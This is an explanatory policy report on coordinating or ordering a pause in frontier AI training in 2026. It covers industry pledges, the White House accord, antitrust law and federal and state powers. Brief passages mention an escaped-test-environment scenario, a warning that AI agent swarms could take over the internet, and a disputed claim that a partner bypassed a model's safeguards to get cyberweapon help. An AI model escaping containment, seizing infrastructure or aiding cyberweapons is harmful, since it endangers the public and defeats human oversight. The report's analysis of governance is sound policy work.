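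A mutual auditor may be closer to existing than an agreement to pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could do the job. It is now called METR, and in 2026 it examined incidents or security at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it lacks a mandate from both companies to alert one to a dangerous finding at the other and to keep both from resuming training.

### The employees' letter of 28 July

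In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier developers described the same incentive problem, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter was published, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. An early tally found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of staff, going by employee numbers on LinkedIn. Senior people were more likely to sign, and those who did included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia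 Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. In a later policy statement, the company called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to be catastrophic, objected that the letter was too mild. He thought calling a good outcome "not guaranteed" was an understatement when some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and others at more than 90%. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but thought security measures would be futile against machines that improve themselves. Other critics suspected a commercial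 motive or feared that international controls would lead to tyranny.

Part of the letter's appeal was that people with different aims could sign it. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping altogether, while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The number of signatures therefore shows strong support for having the means to slow down, but is weak evidence of how many employees would back a particular halt.

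### Proposals from Amodei and Altman

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. In the first step, every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already agreed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

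In terms of the game, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detecting violations, but there is nothing to violate until companies have agreed on a limit, so the second step is crucial. Amodei expects some of the most useful forms of coordination to be legally difficult and to need government support. His plan aims to limit speed, so a company could comply with all of it without ever halting a training run.

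Altman had also told employees in September that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He later explained to them three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

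On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise as the industry became more confident in its safety methods. A company whose next model would exceed them would have to wait, so the proposal could produce a halt, whereas Amodei's plan might only slow progress.

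Altman and Brockman also argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI reports that its own September pause set it back against competitors. But according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they did not explain who would enforce the cap and gave governments no role.

The cap is also hard to measure. OpenAI suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not fully capture what models gain from reasoning at length before they answer. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Without a common measure, companies could not tell whether a rival had exceeded the cap, so a penalty would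 have little effect even if someone were ready to impose it.

### Does the White House accord oblige anyone to stop?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is the only document that year that the heads of most leading American developers signed together with the president. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

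Companies that train or deploy frontier models undertake to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out clause by clause:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
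- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these clauses requires a company to stop training. They specify no compute threshold or dangerous capability that would trigger a halt, and no condition for restarting. The duty to fix problems comes closest, because a board committee might conclude that a fault was too serious to fix while training continued. The company would still make that decision itself, and its rivals would have no duty to stop too.

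Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI companies should police themselves. The outside auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival would learn little from them unless the company published their findings.

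The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that turning the controls into law may make sense over time. They could use those meetings to negotiate a common trigger for stopping. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

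Two later pledges were similar. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak to be effective (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A shutdown mechanism makes a halt possible, but companies still have to agree on when to use it. In December, several of the same companies accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and call for a "human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

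### A conditional pledge by researchers

Individual researchers could also coordinate without waiting for their employers. Under a proposed conditional pledge, each would promise to stop working on frontier training once a stated number of colleagues had promised the same. Economists call this an assurance contract. Because nobody has to act until that number is reached, no researcher faces the worst outcome, which is stopping alone.

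The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* give a rough idea of how much effect such a pledge might have. If every signatory at Anthropic walked out, about nine in ten employees would remain, though the loss would be more damaging than that suggests because so many signatories are senior. But signing a request for tools required little sacrifice, and fewer would probably give up their salaries and shares. Companies could also replace some of them, increasingly with AI systems that do research.

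Enough employees at each leading developer have to join a pledge to stop work. If 1,000 people stopped work and most of them came from one company, the pledge would halt only the company whose staff worried most about safety.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and 1975

Scientists have jointly halted research before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.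 They urged caution with a third kind, which used DNA from animals.

The letter was not legally binding, but scientists kept to it. Berg later recalled that they did so universally, despite the consternation it caused. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines, which were mandatory for researchers it funded but not for private companies.

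The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments is evidence that a voluntary collective halt can hold, but the incentives to break it were much weaker than they are in AI. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their scientists could work on something else for a few months without losing a business. The letter that called for the moratorium described the experiments by what went into the bacteria, so researchers knew whether theirs were covered. They also knew they could argue for ending the halt at an upcoming conference.

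A breach of the moratorium was also easier to detect, because a biologist would have gained from it mainly by publishing the result, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can profit from a secret training run without publishing anything, by using the model for its own research.

Researchers' restraint weakened as the reward for being first grew. In early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. They had broken official rules within a year of publication, even though their funding depended on compliance.

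## Is an agreement to stop legal under competition law?

An agreement between rival AI companies to stop training may be illegal in the United States. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists partly to prevent rivals from agreeing to produce less or improve more slowly. AI companies can usually share safety findings and agree on tests, but agreeing to stop training for six months would carry a serious legal risk unless the government had approved the agreement through a procedure set by Congress.

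### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate parties, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both pause in the summer of 2026 without violating Section 1 if each decided alone.

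Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without asking why the parties made them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, which harm buyers so often that judges see no point in examining each one. A court can imprison executives for up to ten years and fine a company $100 million or more. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret cartels, so an openly announced halt would more likely lead to a civil suit.

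Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what is called the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by delaying better products.
2. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

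Customers who win can recover three times their loss and can collect the full amount from any one member of the conspiracy. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a six-month halt makes the service worth 10% less to them. They lose $120 million, so one company could owe $360 million.

Courts also refuse to enforce promises that violate the Act. If rivals signed an agreement to pause that included a penalty for breaking it, a company that broke it could try to avoid the penalty by arguing that the agreement was illegal.

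### How would three safety agreements fare?

Suppose the companies agree to tell each other when a model escapes its test environment and how they fixed the problem. A court would weigh the effects of this exchange rather than condemn it outright, and would probably find clear benefits and little harm. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that the law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The legal risk grows if the companies also exchange release dates, prices or the planned size of their next training runs, because that would help them slow down together without an explicit agreement.

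Courts also weigh the effects of a common testing standard, including whether experts set it on technical grounds, whether outsiders had a say and whether companies remain free to ignore it. In 1982, the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer used its safety code to discredit a rival's product. An AI test that only the largest developers could afford might raise similar concerns. The legal risk also becomes much greater if the companies promise each other not to train any model that fails the test.

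A joint six-month halt is the most likely of the three to be illegal. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat it as a limit on output and rule it illegal without considering the safety case. The companies could reply that they would still be selling their existing models, and that courts condemn outright only familiar kinds of agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football because teams must cooperate for the sport to exist, but it still struck the limit down. AI companies would have a weaker case, since each can train a model without the others.

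If a court did weigh the effects of a halt, the plaintiffs could easily show harm, because nearly all the leading developers would take part and customers would wait longer for better models. The companies would find it harder to defend the halt on safety grounds. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would therefore have to show that a halt improves competition, perhaps by giving customers products they can trust, and not just that racing is dangerous.

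Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who don't deal with the companies. Plaintiffs could still argue that stopping only the models that failed a test would have been enough. A halt limited to those models therefore has a better chance in court than a fixed six-month halt for everyone.

An agreement to slow research can lead to an antitrust lawsuit even if nobody fixes a price. In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the largest American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. A judge might view an agreement between AI companies more favorably, because they would be delaying a product that might endanger the public, while the car makers had allegedly delayed equipment that would protect it.

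Felstead also assesses the versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. He sees little risk if each company decides for itself and a high risk if they sign an agreement. A mutual auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The notices, checks and penalties that make a halt credible also help plaintiffs prove that the companies had an agreement.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

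On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

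The plaintiffs claim the companies reached their agreement largely on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the employees' letter of July. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that leaving safety to private deals between profit-seeking companies is dangerous.

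The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Praising an essay is not a promise to slow down, and Amodei asked for permission to hold talks, which suggests the companies had not yet settled anything. The July letter was addressed largely to the government, and companies may legally lobby together.

An illegal agreement doesn't have to be in writing. In 2016 a federal judge allowed passengers to pursue a claim that four American airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats. Their evidence included executives' public remarks about "discipline", and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. Anthropic wrote in a public essay, which Felstead quotes, that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify. If a rival responded by slowing down, plaintiffs could describe the exchange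 as an offer and an acceptance.

By early December the case was 11 weeks old and was probably still in its opening stage. Defendants who waive formal delivery of the court papers have 60 days to respond, and judges often take months to decide whether to dismiss a case. Any ruling on whether the alleged agreement was legal is probably years away.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least make them possible. Huamani quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety standards.

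Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would go much further than Amodei's waiver. If the government protected only conversations, companies could plan a halt together but might still break the law by carrying it out.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones work together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later made the same accusation when it called the request "moat-digging",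 since a moat in business is a barrier against competitors.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani.

Only Congress could exempt an agreement to stop from competition law. Without such a law, the FTC and the Justice Department can only promise not to sue, and states and customers could still sue. Informal White House support isn't enough either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme, because that approval had not followed the procedure Congress had set. The voluntary White House accord that Mascellino reported would therefore not protect companies that used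 its regular meetings to agree on a halt.

### Four lawful routes

Companies can reduce the legal risk without a new exemption. Some of these routes would help with shared testing but not with a halt.

| Route | Who must approve? | How long does it take? | Could it cover a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance review letter | The Justice Department | Usually months | In theory, but states and customers could still sue |
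| Standard-setting body | The body's members | Often one to three years | It could set a common trigger, but not protect a joint promise to stop |
| Petition for a common rule | Nobody for the petition; a legislature or regulator for the rule | Months to years | Yes, once the rule is binding |
| Section 708 agreement | The president or a department head, and the attorney general | About three months for a pandemic agreement in 2020 | Possibly, but its main uses have been to secure supplies |

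Companies can describe their plan to the Justice Department and request an advance review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The department can decline to answer, or change its mind later. It can act quickly when it wants to, and in 2020 it promised to answer some pandemic requests within seven days. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. These routes suit an exchange of safety findings better than a halt, because a letter would not stop a customer lawsuit like the one in California.

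Broader guidance could also help. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh a pause's effects instead of condemning it outright.

A standard-setting body made up of experts from companies, universities and government could define a test result that makes further training too dangerous. Each developer could then adopt that trigger on its own. This would solve the problem of vague triggers without a promise between rivals, but no company could be sure that the others would stop. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standard-setting body has to pay if it notifies the competition agencies of its work, but it does not give the same protection to companies that take part.

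**Petitioning government.** The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. They may not privately agree to stop while they wait for the law to pass. Amodei took this route in November, when he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. If a law required every developer to stop at a set danger level, Felstead writes, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy. He considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

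**Section 708 of the Defense Production Act.** This 1950 law is better known for letting the president compel companies to produce what national defence requires. Section 708 instead allows companies to cooperate voluntarily under government supervision:

1. The president, or a department head with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials consult the companies under published rules, with the Justice Department and the FTC able to monitor the talks.
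3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect once the government publishes that finding, and expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that stays within the agreement has a defence against federal antitrust suits and similar state claims, including suits by customers. It must prove that it followed the agreement and the rules, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

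In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. The Energy Department used the same section in 2025 for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies.

In both cases the aim was to secure supplies, while a halt would delay production, so an opponent could argue that Congress never intended a production law to be used that way. But the section allows agreements that help provide for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. In his September essay, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If officials shared that fear, they could argue that pausing the training of such models protects infrastructure.

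Officials would first have to want a halt, and the administration has not shown that it does. Three months is longer than any of the halts of 2026, so officials would need to prepare the agreement before an emergency. They could not use section 708 to force a reluctant developer to join.

### The position in the European Union

A company that sells AI models in Europe must also obey EU competition law, wherever it trains them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The American defence under section 708 does not apply in the EU.

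The European Commission has punished an agreement to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the companies' cooperation, such as standardizing the opening for refilling the cleaning fluid. European law therefore also treats a technical standard more leniently than a joint decision to slow progress.

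Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Safer models might count as a benefit, but a halt by every leading developer could easily fail the last condition. Companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, but they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question.

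Companies that agree to stop training would be in a stronger legal position if a treaty required them to stop. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, Article 101 does not cover agreements that only ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding international treaty.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred government regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not publish a count, so the survey is more useful for seeing the range of opinion than for judging how common each view is.

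Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. An agreed slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. This concern is more serious for a broad exemption than for a halt with a fixed end date and government supervision.

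Felstead, by contrast, argues that legal uncertainty alone can prevent useful cooperation. Even if a court might eventually approve a pause, a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general. He too opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow procedure for safety agreements, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

Altman's reply to Amodei suggests that fear of antitrust law does not prevent all cooperation. Existing law, with clearer guidance, is probably enough to let companies share findings or agree on tests. A joint halt is different because the companies would be promising to give up the competition that the law protects. An exemption would make that promise legal, but companies would still be tempted to break it.

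## What could a government order under existing law?

A government that can order a halt doesn't need rival companies to agree on one. No American statute was written to stop a specific domestic training run within a day because it is dangerous, so federal officials would have to adapt a power that Congress created for another purpose.

| Power | Legal trigger | Whom it binds | Does it reach training inside the US? |
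|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president judges an order necessary for national defence; some orders also need a shortage | Companies that supply the goods, services or facilities | Possibly, by redirecting the chips |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Only if foreigners have an interest in the run |
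| Export controls | The Commerce Department decides that an export needs a licence | The company that receives the notice | No, but they can keep foreign staff off the work |
| Federal contracts and grants | An agency decides to attach a condition or end the funding | Contractors and grant holders | Only if the developer wants the money enough |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives officials their best legal argument, though not a strong one. Title I lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that receives a "rated" order must complete it before lower-rated or unrated work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025) explains.

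Officials could use a rated order to take the chips away from a training run. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company, the Pentagon could order the same chips from that company and displace the run. At two dollars per chip-hour, all 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $4.8 million a day. The Pentagon would need real defence work for the chips, because a judge could easily see through a purchase meant to leave them idle. A developer that owns its chips could refuse the order, since companies may reject rated orders for services they don't sell.

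Allocation is more direct, since a directive under Commerce Department regulations can require a company to stop producing an item or using certain facilities. But the regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing real hardship in the civilian market. Advanced chips may well be scarce, but officials would be taking them to prevent a model from being built, not to supply anyone else. By contrast, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in April 2020, it kept masks and gloves in the country for hospitals that needed them.

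A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, but the maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be too small to deter a frontier developer, so officials would depend on the threat of prison or a court injunction.

In court, the developer could argue, as opponents of a section 708 halt could, that the Act is meant to increase production. It could also cite the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials therefore couldn't use the Act to seize a data centre.

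Presidents have so far used the Act to seek information or models from AI companies. The Biden administration required developers to report their safety test results, as Boak (2024) described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Officials could use that power to learn of a dangerous run, but not to stop it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands. Hegseth dropped the threat, so no court ruled on whether the order would have been legal.

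The compulsory powers may also be unavailable when officials need them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap spending package, extended them only to 11 December 2026. Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between companies, does not expire.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 carries far heavier penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

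This could stop a Chinese company from training on rented American chips, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training on its own chips in Texas. Officials might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, or to foreign spies who want to steal the weights. A judge could answer that owning shares in a company does not amount to having an interest in one of its training runs, and that the danger from the model itself originates in the United States.

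The courts have also read the Act narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the Act to restrict the flow of "informational materials" across borders. Judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that AI models and their outputs may qualify for the same protection. This protection would do more for a developer whose foreign customers lose access than for one whose unfinished model has never left its servers.

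### Export controls and the order to Anthropic

The government has used only one of the four powers, export controls, to take a frontier model out of service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

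The department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company and takes effect without public notice. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had to.

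So officials can use export controls to stop something within a day. But the letter controlled only access to finished models. Americans who train a model in the United States export nothing, and the letter did not prevent Anthropic from training its next model.

A similar letter could slow a run by restricting who works on it. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest example of such technology. A licence requirement for the weights of an unfinished model would therefore shut out every employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, while the remaining staff could continue the run.

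The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

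Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The two sides still disagree about whether the order was needed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and a proportionate response to them.

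### Federal contracts and public money

An agency can end a contract with a developer or attach conditions to a new one, which the developer must accept to get the money. This gives the government limited leverage because frontier developers depend little on federal money. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of what the company raised in its stock market debut.

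The government can increase the pressure on a developer by restricting other companies' use of its products. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts defence contractors' use of its products, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. An analysis in Lawfare found that the designation went beyond the statute and that Hegseth's public statements had weakened the government's case. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and kept training models.

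Funding gives a government far more control over a field that depends on public money. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals.

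The pause initially affected 21 projects. Officials could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Over three years, the National Institutes of Health exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 remained on hold until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky project before funding it. Reviewers approved two influenza projects in 2018.

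This worked quickly because the agency knew which projects it paid for and could write to each researcher. It had no such power over researchers it did not fund, so the White House could only ask privately funded laboratories to pause. A developer that pays for its own training run would be in the same position as those laboratories.

Even grant holders could argue about what the pause covered. In 2016 the agency reviewed bat coronavirus experiments planned by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. It decided that the pause did not cover them because it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous to people. As a precaution, it told the researchers to stop if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Officials regulating AI would have a similar problem if they defined a covered run by the capabilities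 its developer expects.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has restricted the release of finished models but opposes a general slowdown in training. Its June 2026 executive order explicitly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic.

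OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that complying with a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just made an example of a rival. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration also wrote a framework for reviewing frontier models but had still not published it in October. Companies therefore can't easily tell what would lead officials to intervene.

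Condon reported that Trump made his remark about not "putting on brakes" in September, shortly after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of Trump's AI task force, took a harder line with AI companies, promising to use export controls and other executive powers against those that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

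The threat of losing foreign customers may be more useful than the law behind it. A developer that fears losing them might stop a run when officials ask, even if no court would uphold an order to stop. But a developer can also refuse if it doubts that officials will carry out the threat.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used in later reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

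No California official can order a developer to stop training under SB 53, but the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised to halt at a certain danger level and keeps training, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the voluntary promises only a little legal force, because a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and $1 million is less than the cost of running the example cluster for six hours.

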